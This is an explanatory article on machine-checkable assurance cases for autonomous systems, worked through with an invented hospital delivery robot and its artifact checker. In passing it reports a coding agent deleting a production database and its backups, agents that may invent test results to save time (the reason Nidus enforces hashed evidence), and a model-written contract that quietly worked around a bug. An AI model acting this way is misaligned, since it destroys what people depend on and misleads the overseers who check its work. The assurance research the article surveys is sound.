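# Machine-checkable assurance cases for autonomous systems: checking required artifacts and replay status

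## What is an assurance case, and which parts of it can a machine check?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When its main claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Regulators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and some medical devices require such cases, and researchers are adapting the method to driverless vehicles, robots and software agents. The arguments tend to be very large, which is one reason to have a program do part of the checking.

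### Claim, argument and evidence

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the international standard on the structure of assurance cases, defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim". The argument rests on tangible evidence and holds in a given context. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops before contact". Evidence is anything observed, measured or proved that bears on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

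In practice, the argument is a hierarchy of small steps. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) distinguishes reasoning steps, which derive a claim from smaller claims, from evidential steps, which support a claim directly with evidence.

An assurance case differs from ordinary compliance with a standard because it puts the argument in writing. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. A developer shows that the team has met them, but nobody has to write down why meeting them makes the software adequate. The approach has worked very well. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to software failing to meet its requirements. But he adds that "we do not really know why" the practices are effective, which is a problem for new kinds of systems.

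The ISO definition uses the word "sound", which in logic describes an argument with true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Rushby thinks real cases fall short of that, since nobody can test every path through even moderately sized software, and he treats them as arguments that strongly support a conclusion without proving it. The ISO standard sets no requirements on the quality of a case's contents, so a case can have exactly the prescribed structure and still be bad. The standard lists possible sources of doubt (the inference, the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence) and leaves readers to judge whether the evidence suffices.

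### Why regulators asked for safety cases

British nuclear engineers were writing safety cases for plant designs soon after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957. An act of 1965 requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and Wilkinson (2002) writes in *Safety Cases* that an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens concluded more generally that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions, and that precautions should be in proportion to the risk. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore safety regulation, gives the practical reason that the regulator cannot be on site all the time and the operator knows the plant better than any inspector will.

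An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin in 1976. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write a safety report on their own sites. The offshore oil industry was still outside this regime on 6 July 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an offshore installation in British waters without a case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator.

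Rushby writes that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to say how much of that drop was due to safety cases. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case, though many found the process too bureaucratic.

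In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based emergency shutdown system. Engineers found no good way to fit computers into a safety case written as a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. The later term "assurance case" covers the use of this method for security, environmental harm and other properties as well as safety.

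Some of this history should make one wary of automated checking. Regulators moved to safety cases partly to end what Rushby calls a "check the box" mentality, and a program that checks files off a list appears to automate that approach. Wilkinson also recalls that inspectors often found a mismatch between an installation and its case. Some well-run sites had submitted poor cases, and some poor sites had submitted flattering ones. Reading the documents alone would not have revealed these mismatches.

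### Autonomous systems, and an invented robot

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes an autonomous system as one that pursues predefined goals as the situation demands, without human control or detailed programming. Driverless vehicles and mobile robots fit this description. So do software agents, which are programs built around an AI model that use tools to edit files, run commands and call other services.

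Autonomous systems are hard to assure with the older checklist approach. An engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong with a conventional machine, such as one with a light barrier that cuts the power when someone reaches in. A robot that steers around people relies on software trained on data, and on many unstated assumptions about what it will meet. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of trained classifiers in 2022 at between one in ten and one in a thousand. The strictest level in the machinery standards they discuss allows a safety function to fail at most once in ten thousand demands. Better models have probably narrowed that gap, but the developer still has to explain why the combination of safety measures is enough, and a checklist doesn't include that explanation.

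With software agents, the problem is more often that nobody checked. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording what coding agents do and on what evidence, reports that about one in four episodes that changed code in its developers' own corpus ended unverified, even though a person was at the end of every episode. The damage can be serious. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) cites a company founder's report from April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in a single call. When asked to explain, the agent produced a fluent list of the safety rules it had broken.

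Suppose a robot delivers medicines and linen in a hospital, and its developer claims that it stops before contact when a person steps out in front of it within its operational design domain. An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the designer intends the system to work, and safety engineers normally limit their claims to it (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). This robot's domain is the level, dry, lit corridors of one hospital, at walking speed, so a freshly mopped floor lies outside it.

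Even this claim is too loose to check. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim for a robot should also identify the versions of the system and its models, its body and tools, its tasks, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Otherwise nobody can tell which robot the evidence is about. Suppose the developer adds these details and supplies six items in support:

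| Required item | What it contains | Why the case needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Ways in which the robot could hurt someone | Shows which dangers the developer considered |
| Software build hash | A fingerprint of the exact software on the robot | Ties the evidence to one version |
| Logs and seeds of 1,000 simulated encounters | Records of simulated people stepping out, with the numbers that started each run's random generator | Shows how the whole system behaves in varied situations |
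| Field-test log | Measurements from the real robot in a real corridor | Tests whether the simulation resembles the hospital |
| Proof about the stopping controller | A mathematical proof that the controller halts the robot within a set distance of receiving a warning | Covers every situation in the mathematical model |
| Signed review | A named engineer's assessment of the case | Records who judged the argument, and what they concluded |

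The items depend on each other. The proof covers only what happens after the sensors report a person, so it doesn't help if they report the person too late. The simulations address late detection, provided that simulated people look enough like real ones to the robot's sensors. The field test checks that assumption, but only for the few encounters the testers had time to stage.

### Logs, hashes and manifests

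Each of these items is an artifact, any stored item that the case relies on, such as a log, test report, proof, model, configuration file or review. A log is a file in which a system records events as they happen. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026) is a case study of a single automated software-development system. Each record in that system holds a run identifier, the time, checksums of the input and output files, a count of exceptions and a final status.

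Those checksums do the same job as a hash, which is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. If someone changes a single digit in the robot's field-test log, the log's hash changes completely, so a program can compare two short strings instead of two long files. The hash doesn't show whether the contents are true, because a log of invented measurements can be hashed in the same way.

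A manifest is a machine-readable list of the artifacts, with their versions and hashes. The ISO standard describes something similar, an "assurance case report" with a complete index from which a reader can assemble the whole case. *HALO* (2026), a study of how to control which actions an agent may execute, includes manifests of SHA-256 hashes in its evidence package, along with raw traces, console logs, the exact commands and records of the computing environment. Its launcher records the state of the source code, the build settings and the hash of the finished program before each launch. *HALO* bases its reproduction package on runs with a complete manifest and keeps earlier traces only as auxiliary evidence.

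### Six meanings of "checked"

Someone who reports that the robot's case has "been checked" could mean any of six things:

1. Is the artifact present?
2. Is it unaltered?
3. Does it belong to this version of the system?
4. Does it agree with the other artifacts?
5. Can the run be replayed?
6. Does it support the claim?

A program can do most of the checking for the first five, once people have written down what it should look for, but only some of it for the sixth.

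A program can check for required files by looking for each one listed in the manifest, but it is harder to define what counts as present. The automated development system mentioned above left 167 logs and 38 receipts in 73 directories for 152 runs, because related runs sometimes shared a directory. A program that expected one directory per run would have wrongly reported 79 directories missing. It is worse to accept a file that does not provide the required evidence. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a study of three agent systems, covers a document that set out tests a batch of work still had to pass. The study does not count this document as proof of passing, but a program that looked only for a file with the right name might have done so.

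The program checks that a file is unaltered by recomputing the file's hash and comparing the result with the hash in the manifest. A match means that the file is the same as when someone made the manifest. The check can't detect earlier changes, such as a technician's edits to the field-test log the day before.

The version check catches a more ordinary failure, which engineers call stale evidence. Suppose that engineers retune the robot's brakes on Tuesday, and the 1,000 simulations date from Monday. Every log is present and unaltered, but they all describe the robot as it was before the change. *Soei*'s developers ask of any change whether the evidence is newer than the change. Dates alone are a crude guide, since a simulation run on Wednesday may still have used Monday's software. It is safer for each log to include the build hash, which the program can compare with the one on the robot.

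Artifacts can also pass each of these checks individually and still contradict each other. The proof might assume a top speed of 1.0 metre per second while the field-test log shows the robot moving at 1.4. The hazard list might include people in wheelchairs when all 1,000 simulated people were standing adults. A program can catch both contradictions, but only if somebody has recorded speeds and types of person in a form it can read. If wheelchairs appear only in prose, ordinary comparison rules will miss the contradiction.

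Replay means reproducing the recorded result from the stored material. With the same software, settings and seed, the developer can try to rerun a simulated encounter. The field test can't be repeated exactly, because nobody will step into the corridor in quite the same way, but a program can still recompute from the logged distances whether the robot stopped in time. *Beyond Object Validation* treats replay as a matter of degree. It gives its top grade to evidence that the researchers could rerun or inspect directly, and its lowest to intentions and historical accounts that nobody has currently reproduced. The researchers reran the available checks themselves in July 2026, but no outside organisation had replicated any of the three systems.

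Support is the remaining part, and machines already handle some of it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a program that reads a verification tool's report, finds the requirement it concerns, looks up the claim linked to that requirement and enters the result in the case. A result from PRISM, which checks probabilistic models, counts as a success only if every row is true, while the proof assistant Isabelle returns a single true or false. The program enters failures as well as successes, so the case shows the current state of verification. But the link between requirement and claim must already exist, and the procedure doesn't check whether it is the right one.

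Rushby proposes that machines check the reasoning steps too. If people state these strictly enough, a theorem prover can confirm that a claim follows from the smaller claims beneath it. He calls the proposal radical, and in 2015 he left open whether it was feasible in practice. He leaves the evidential steps to judgement. For example, someone has to judge whether 1,000 simulated encounters justify believing that the sensors will detect a nurse backing out of a doorway with a trolley. People can attach probabilities to such questions and compute with them, but someone has to supply the numbers, and Rushby notes that credible ones are often very hard to get.

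Several good pieces of evidence can also provide weaker support together than they seem to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without asking whether it shares a common cause of failure. Suppose the robot's proof and its simulator both take the braking distance from the same supplier's data sheet. If the sheet is wrong, both are wrong, so the two results are not independent confirmation. A program can flag the shared source if both artifacts name it, but the reviewer has to decide how much to lower confidence.

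## How is an assurance case written so that a program can check it?

A reader can follow the hospital robot's case in ordinary prose, but a program can follow it only if somebody marks where each claim begins and ends and which evidence belongs to it. Most ways of doing this derive from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s for drawing arguments as diagrams. Some later tools generate the case from a design, and others keep it inside a program that checks mathematical proofs.

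### The argument as a graph

GSN has six kinds of element. A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, a strategy (a parallelogram) explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and a solution (a circle) points to evidence. The other three record context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

The GSN standard gives its drawing rules in prose. Denney and Pai (2013), in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, turned them into a definition that a program can apply. A case, or part of one, is a tuple ⟨N, l, t, →⟩. N is the set of nodes. The labelling function l gives each node one of six types: goal (g), strategy (s), evidence (e), assumption (a), justification (j) or context (c). A second function, t, gives the node's contents, and → is the set of connectors. The connectors must form a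 finite directed acyclic graph, so nobody who follows the arrows can arrive back at the starting point. There are four more rules:

1. Every root, meaning a node with no arrow into it, is a goal.
2. Connectors leave only goals and strategies: if n → m, then l(n) is g or s.
3. Goals do not connect to other goals: if n → m and l(n) = g, then l(m) is s, e, a, j or c.
4. Strategies do not connect to other strategies or to evidence: if n → m and l(n) = s, then l(m) is g, a, j or c.

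The function t appears in none of these rules, so a program can apply them all without looking at a word of the text. Here are two attempts at part of the robot's case:

| Element | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The robot stops before contact | The robot stops before contact |
| Strategy | Argue from simulated encounters | Argue over each kind of person in the corridor |
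| Smaller goals | None | It stops for standing adults; it stops for people in wheelchairs |
| Evidence | Logs of 1,000 simulated encounters | The same logs, under both smaller goals |
| Result | Rejected under rule 4 | Accepted |

The first attempt linked a strategy directly to the logs. To fix this, the author can add the missing goal between them, perhaps "the robot stopped in time in all 1,000 simulated encounters". Once the goal is stated, a reader can ask how far success in simulation applies to a real corridor.

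The second attempt obeys every rule, but its goal about wheelchairs would be false if the real robot's sensor scanned at chest height and missed anyone sitting down. If all the simulated people were standing adults, the logs would have no bearing on that goal. The program would still accept them, because it doesn't check whether evidence is relevant. Similarly, the ban on cycles stops an author from supporting A with B and B with A, but not from supporting A with the same claim in different words.

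Rule 3 is stricter than GSN itself, which lets one goal support another directly. Denney and Pai (2022) defend the rule in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, arguing that a strategy between goals makes the author explain why the smaller goals support the larger one. They concede that practitioners often break the rule, and their tool, AdvoCATE, allows both conventions. This version also lets authors mark goals and strategies as undeveloped and attach searchable data to nodes, such as a hazard's severity and likelihood. Its strict form doesn't allow two goals to share an item of evidence. If the robot's proof and simulator both depend on one supplier's data sheet, the author has to draw the sheet twice, which makes it look like two sources.

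Well-formedness rules can also cover records outside the diagram. *SafeDSE* (2026) describes a tool that designs safety-related software architectures and generates a GSN argument for each design. Every branch must end either in evidence that cites at least one passed record in the check log, or in a goal marked undeveloped with a stated reason. The generator does not produce arguments that break this rule. For example, it leaves undeveloped the goal that each detected fault brings the system to a safe state in time. A rule like this would reject the canteen menu, but it would accept the claim about wheelchairs because the simulations did pass. *SafeDSE* warns that a well-formed argument may still be inadequate.

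### Links with types and attributes

An arrow in GSN leads to a piece of evidence but carries little information about it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from an industry body called the Object Management Group, adds much of the missing information. A metamodel specifies what kinds of item a model may contain and how they may connect. SACM covers GSN and similar notations. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) describes SACM's three parts: arguments, artifacts, and a terminology that fixes the meaning of terms in claims.

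In SACM, each link is a separate object with a type. An "asserted inference" connects premises to a conclusion, "asserted evidence" connects an artifact to a claim, and "asserted context" connects a claim to the setting in which to read it. Claims and links both have a status, such as assumed, axiomatic (needing no further support), needing support, or defeated. A link can also have a flag showing that the evidence counts against the claim.

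This lets a reviewer of the robot's case object to the link between the simulation logs and the claim. The logs may be accurate, and the robot may stop for wheelchairs, but the logs don't show that it does. The reviewer can therefore mark only the link as defeated.

Artifacts also have attributes, including a version and a date, which a program needs to detect stale evidence. In Nemouchi and colleagues' implementation, both are plain text, so someone writing the robot's case could type "latest" into the version field instead of the software build hash, and a program would have no hash to compare.

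### A case generated from a design

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) presents a tool that generates an argument from a model of the system's architecture, so the engineer doesn't have to write individual nodes. The model is written in AADL, a language for describing processors, programs, memory and the connections between them. The engineer writes general rules about what would justify a claim, and the tool applies them wherever they fit. For instance, one rule accepts that other programs can't alter a process's memory if the process runs on the secure operating system kernel seL4. A few rules can produce a large case because each may apply to many parts of the model.

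The team's example comes from a US military research programme on protecting drones from cyberattack. The claim is that a quadcopter's motor controller takes messages from the ground station and from nowhere else. No other sender can get a message through a component named Decrypt, so it is enough to show that everything reaching the motor controller has passed Decrypt. Resolute works backwards:

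1. It takes each connection that ends at the motor controller.
2. It accepts the connection if it carries sensor data.
3. Otherwise, nothing may be able to alter the messages on the way, and the sender must either be Decrypt or itself receive only messages that have passed Decrypt.
4. To establish the second alternative, it repeats the procedure for the sender.

In the passing case, Resolute traces the connections back through the stability and navigation software and marks each claim as proved. The failing case uses the same claims and rules, but its model adds a safety controller that may bypass Decrypt and send messages directly, so the top claim fails. The component added for safety broke the security argument, and Resolute detected this without anyone having to remember that the two were connected.

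A claim that fails the check may still be true, because the rules list sufficient grounds for a claim, not all possible grounds. A pass doesn't rule out forged sensor readings, because step 2 accepts sensor data without further checks. In 2014, Resolute also had no way to record context and assumptions, though the team thought it would be easy to add them as informal notes.

A similar rule for the hospital robot might require every command to the wheels to go through the stopping controller. If an engineer adds a maintenance joystick wired directly to the motors, the case fails only if the joystick is also added to the model. Gacek and colleagues were developing tools to generate configuration data and connecting code from the AADL model, which would make mismatches between model and system less likely, at least for software.

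### A case inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs, and which accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Nemouchi and colleagues built SACM into Isabelle, one of the best-known proof assistants, with commands for creating claims, artifacts and links. If an author links Claim A to a Claim B that doesn't exist, Isabelle reports an error, then another wherever the text refers to the broken link. After each edit, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on the change.

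Isabelle/SACM was tried on Tokeneer, a well-known test case for formal methods. Tokeneer controls the door to a secure area. A visitor presents a card, Tokeneer cross-checks three certificates on it and usually reads a fingerprint, and the door unlocks once the visitor removes the card. The first of its six security requirements sets out which credentials Tokeneer must hold whenever it unlocks the door. Praxis, which built Tokeneer, had written a mathematical specification but gave only semi-formal arguments for the six requirements.

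*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) takes this much further, with a model of Tokeneer that has 60 state variables, 38 main operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. Isabelle checked several hundred proofs that the operations preserve the invariants, and then proofs of three security properties. The team found that the original specification lacked a few invariants that the proofs needed, although independent assessors had already certified Tokeneer to the fifth of seven assurance levels.

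In the finished case, a claim that Tokeneer meets a requirement links to an artifact, and the artifact refers to the theorem. Isabelle checks that the theorem exists and has a valid proof, but not that it means the same thing as the English claim. The team kept claims outside Isabelle's logic because putting them inside would have left no room for informal reasoning. A program therefore checks the proofs completely, but checks the argument around them only for sound references and structure.

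Tokeneer is also an unusually easy subject because it has few inputs and its designers specified it mathematically from the start. A robot that must recognise people in a corridor has no comparably precise specification.

### From a robot requirement to a recorded result

For robots, the York researchers have concentrated on the control software. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that ends with a program entering verification results in the assurance case. It starts with a model in RoboChart, a language for drawing software as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. An engineer restates each requirement using one of nine templates, and the rest is automatic. The software picks a matching formal template, fills in the names and sends the resulting assertion to one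 of three tools. FDR searches a model's possible behaviours for forbidden ones, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle checks proofs.

One example is a robot that looks for dangerous gas and must drop a flag when it finds some. In template form, the requirement is "when `stop` occurs, `flag` shall also be seen", where `stop` is the signal for dangerous gas. The generated assertion compares sequences of events and excludes only those in which something else happens after the signal and before the flag. A robot that froze on finding gas would produce no such sequence, so it would pass, even though the template's wording seems to require the flag to drop. The example's separate requirement that the software never deadlock would catch the frozen robot, but an engineer who relied on the first template alone could easily misread the result. Yan and colleagues state that the formal template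 defines the requirement's meaning, so there is no earlier formal meaning to compare it with.

Another example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. Its battery holds 20 units, each move uses one, and the charging station restores four at a time. The first requirement is that, for each office, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5. PRISM explored 643,972 states and returned "true" in 40 to 44 seconds for each of the first three offices. The example is meant to demonstrate the templates. As a safety requirement it would be weak, because a robot that always ran out of power somewhere, with a one-in-eight chance for each office, would satisfy it. The other two requirements are that the robot averages more than eight moves before running out and that at least one possible path avoids getting stuck. A robot could meet all three and still run out of power in a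 corridor on most of its rounds.

The pipeline also records failed checks, but the entry doesn't include the counterexample (the sequence of events that broke the requirement), so an engineer has to get it from the tool by hand. After a repair, the new result replaces the old one. This keeps the case current but removes the failure from it, so a reviewer who wants to know how many attempts came before the pass will need other records.

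The evaluation covers four robots and twelve assertions, all chosen by the team. The largest model has 25 states and 35 transitions. Producing the assertions and evidence took well under a second per robot, not counting verification.

### Proofs written by language models

Writing formal proofs used to take experts months or years, and language models now do much of it. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build machine-checked cases for libraries in C, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. Their framework, Accord, has a model write a contract for each function, stating what the caller must provide and what the function then guarantees. The model also writes a proof that the code keeps the contract, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the proof.

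The study covers 259 functions in seven cases, including three modules of openHiTLS, an industrial cryptographic library. Accord produced proofs of memory safety for all 259, which means the code never accesses memory it shouldn't. For only two cases, a red-black tree data structure and the digital signature scheme ML-DSA, Accord also produced proofs that the code computes the right results.

The verification tools don't support some features of C, including some uses of the "goto" jump, so Accord rewrote the unsupported parts in ways meant to preserve their behaviour and presented the changes for human review. A translator then turned the C into a simpler language, Clight, and the proofs are about the Clight version. The trusted base, meaning the components that must work correctly for the result to be meaningful, therefore includes the translator and the mathematical definition of Clight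 as well as Rocq's core. The proofs also rely on listed assumptions about functions outside the library.

Li and colleagues give an example of a proof that succeeds but is useless. Suppose a function adds an item to a list. One contract guarantees only that some list is in memory afterwards. Another guarantees the old list with the new item at the front. Rocq accepts proofs of both, but under the first contract a caller can't work out even how long the list is. A contract can also set conditions so strict that no call meets them, which would make a safety theorem vacuously true. To rule this out, Accord constructs a sample sequence of permitted calls that uses every function in the library's interface.

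A person still has to decide whether the contracts match the library's purpose, which took an estimated ten minutes to eight hours per case. In one openHiTLS module, the model had written a contract that restricted the order of calls. A reviewer asked why, and found that calls in another order made the code read past the end of its memory. Without the reviewer, the restriction would have worked around the bug and the proof would still have succeeded. The maintainers have since fixed the bug.

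### Is it worth formalising the whole argument?

The entire argument could also be written in logic so that a machine could check all of it. *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (Graydon, 2015) surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formalisation. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formalisation could solve.

In an assurance case, "formal" can mean a fixed syntax, symbols in place of words, or strict deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Denney and Pai's rules provide only a fixed syntax. Rushby proposes that a theorem prover should check the reasoning steps, which requires all three. Machines could then check the logic, leaving scarce experts free to judge the premises.

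Graydon's counterexample has three lines of code, which state that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that anything that is a bank is next to whatever banks are next to. The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has two meanings and the program represents both with one symbol. The example also counts against Rushby's suggested division of work. Experts have to see how the argument uses the premises, because each premise looks fine by itself and experts who saw only the premises might approve them all.

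A team led by William Greenwell examined three real safety arguments and reported 45 flaws. Sixteen were reasons that didn't suit the claim, ten were misuses of language, and five were omissions of key evidence. According to Graydon, none of the types of flaw is strictly a fault of logical form, and a proof checker could miss all of them.

But that count is limited evidence, because it covers only three arguments and relies on human reviewers, who would miss any logical slips that people tend to overlook. Each of the two reviewers missed flaws that the other had found, which supporters of machine checking cite as a reason for it. Graydon accepts that nobody knows how well people spot errors of form, and proposes experiments to find out. In one, a group would review an argument for every kind of fallacy while another group left the formal ones to a machine, and the experimenters would compare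 the groups' times and count the fallacies each missed. Others would measure how well managers and mechanical engineers understand an argument written in symbols. Rushby had also called for experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to admit that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

Later work has answered some of this indirectly. Foster and colleagues agree that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case. The invariants they found missing from Tokeneer show that formalisation can expose errors, but those errors were in the specification, not in the argument built on it. Accord weakens the objection about cost, at least for proofs about programs. It doesn't address the objection about readers, because a ward manager who has to approve the hospital robot won't read Rocq. Both projects demonstrate their methods on chosen systems and don't make the comparisons of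 reviewers that Graydon asked for.

On this evidence, a fixed syntax and checked references seem worth having, because they take little effort, catch some real mistakes and leave the argument in English. Proofs are worth having for parts of a system that engineers can describe exactly, such as a stopping controller or a cryptographic library. There is still little evidence that turning the rest of the argument into symbols helps.

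### The model and the machine

Even a perfect proof applies only to the model it was written for. RoboChart represents a physical robot only by the variables, events and operations it provides to the software. In the mail robot's model, the battery loses exactly one unit per move, regardless of the battery's age or the mail's weight. Yan and colleagues don't evaluate whether their models match the robots because they treat that as a separate task.

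Suppose the hospital robot's stopping proof assumes a speed of 1.0 metre per second and a constant deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared. A machine moving at speed v with constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the robot's stopping distance is 0.5 metres. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration to 0.6, the distance grows to 0.83 metres, and the robot would hit someone standing 0.7 metres away. Isabelle would still accept the proof on replay, because the theorem remains correct for the deceleration it assumes.

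The proof could also fail to hold for the real robot if the running code differs from the model, the compiler has a bug, or the sensor reports a person half a second late. Accord narrows the gap between code and model by working from the source code, but its proofs don't cover sensors or brakes.

The practical remedy is to write each such assumption into the case as a goal with its own evidence. For example, engineers can test the claim that "the robot brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared or more on this floor", and the field-test log might support it. A program can then check that the log exists and that the figure in it is high enough. Someone still has to repeat the measurement when the tyres wear or the hospital changes its floor polish.

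## How does a checker decide whether the required artifacts are in order?

Before a program can check a braking figure, somebody must specify that the case needs a field-test log, where the log should be, and which version of the robot it should describe. The program can then examine each artifact separately and compare the artifacts with each other. It has to repeat these checks whenever the robot changes.

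### Where the list of required artifacts comes from

A checker's requirements can come from published guidance, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a process for assuring a whole system in its surroundings. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, the process has eight stages, and following them produces artifacts that engineers can combine into a safety case. A checker could require certain artifacts from each stage, but someone would first have to turn the guidance into file types and fields.

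Another source is a pattern, which is an argument with blanks to fill in, such as "the risk from hazard H is acceptable, as evidence E shows". If the hospital robot's hazard list has twelve entries, the completed pattern requires twelve pieces of evidence.

An organisation can also write a profile, a set of rules for one kind of product. For example, *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for infrastructure that connects software agents, requires anyone who deploys a service to supply the source version, the built program, the configuration and the results of a smoke test, which is a short trial. The test must include one request that should succeed and one that should fail, because otherwise a service that accepted every request would pass.

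Whatever its source, the list of required artifacts shouldn't depend on which files survived. Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studied this problem in continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing software after each change. A workflow file states which jobs should run and under what conditions. Suppose it calls for tests on Windows and Linux, and the Windows record goes missing. A program that infers the requirements from the remaining records will find only the successful Linux job and pass the run.

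Zhang's method takes the required jobs from the workflow file and keeps a fixed inventory of the records that the collector captured. If the program can't tell whether a job's condition held, it withholds approval. Zhang compared this with three simpler methods on 45 small cases, also written by Zhang, of which 14 deserved to pass:

| How the program sets the requirements | Wrongly passed (of 31) | Wrongly blocked (of 14) |
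|---|---|---|
| Zhang's full method | 0 | 0 |
| Infer them from the surviving records | 12 | 2 |
| Treat unknown conditions as "job not required" | 3 | 0 |
| Require every job regardless of conditions | 1 | 5 |

In another test, on a real 12-job run, the method passed the complete set of records and blocked all 4,095 sets in which one or more records had been emptied.

The method is so strict that it approved none of the 160 runs Zhang collected from six open-source projects for evaluation, because the archives didn't establish which version of the workflow had governed each run. Zhang had chosen equal numbers of successful and failed runs, so the method may have blocked some that should have passed. Teams would have to start recording the workflow version for each run before they got any useful verdicts. The method also can't detect a record that the collector dropped before making the inventory.

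### The procedure, and a run on the robot's manifest

With a list in hand, the checker can proceed as follows:

1. Compare the required list with the manifest, and report any required item that the manifest omits.
2. Look for each file.
3. Open the file in the expected format and confirm that it has the required fields.
4. Recompute the file's hash and compare it with the hash in the manifest.
5. Compare the system version named in the artifact with the version under assessment.
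6. Apply the rules that connect artifacts, such as "the speed in the proof is at least the top speed in the field-test log".
7. Carry the results up the argument and report a status for each claim.

In step 4, a missing hash should count as a failure. *Nidus* (2026) describes a system that enforces engineering rules on AI agents and rejects evidence that has no hash or comes from a source outside an approved list. Agents can't compute the hash themselves. A single tool runs the tests, hashes the test files and submits the result in one operation, so an agent can't submit test evidence without running the tests. This is meant to stop agents from inventing results to save time. *Nidus* does not claim to stop colluding insiders or someone who alters the enforcing program.

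Step 5 may require several comparisons. *OpenAgenet* calls for at least four: the source version, the lock files (which list the exact outside libraries used), the hash of the built program and the identifier of the version actually running. If any of them differ, the test result doesn't apply to the deployed program. For example, the same source code can behave differently when built with a newer library.

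Step 7 needs more statuses than pass and fail. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool that checks the evidence behind changes made by coding agents. The tool's statuses are ok, weak, unreviewed, stale, escalated, failed, refuted and missing. The distinctions matter because each status calls for a different response. Engineers need to find or produce missing evidence and rerun a stale test, whereas a failed test probably means they have to fix the product.

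Suppose that the hospital robot now runs a software build whose hash begins with c41e. Engineers ran the 1,000 simulations on build 9b07, before they retuned the brakes. Someone has also moved the field-test log to another folder without updating the manifest. The checker's report on the files might look like this:

| Required item | Present | Format | Hash | Build | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
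| Hazard list | Yes | Valid | Matches | Applies to all builds | OK |
| Software build hash | Yes | Valid | Matches | c41e | OK |
| Logs and seeds of 1,000 simulated encounters | Yes | Valid | Matches | 9b07 | Stale |
| Field-test log | No | – | – | – | Missing |
| Proof about the stopping controller | Yes | Valid | Matches | c41e | OK |
| Signed review | Yes | Valid | Matches | c41e | OK |

It would then report on the claims:

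| Claim | Required support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the ways in which the robot could hurt someone | Hazard list | Artifacts in order |
| The controller halts the robot within the set distance of a warning | Proof | Artifacts in order |
| The robot stops in time in simulated encounters | Simulation logs | Stale: rerun on c41e |
| The simulation resembles the hospital | Field-test log | Missing |
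| The robot stops before contact | The four claims above | Open: two supporting claims unresolved |

"Open" doesn't mean that the robot is unsafe. The new brakes may be better than the old ones, but the case has no simulation results to show it.

The signed review may not be reliable, because an engineer approved the case for build c41e even though the case's simulations came from build 9b07. The checker still marked the review "OK" because the file itself is fine. To catch this, the developer could require each review to list the hashes of the artifacts it covers, and add a rule that those artifacts must all apply to the same build.

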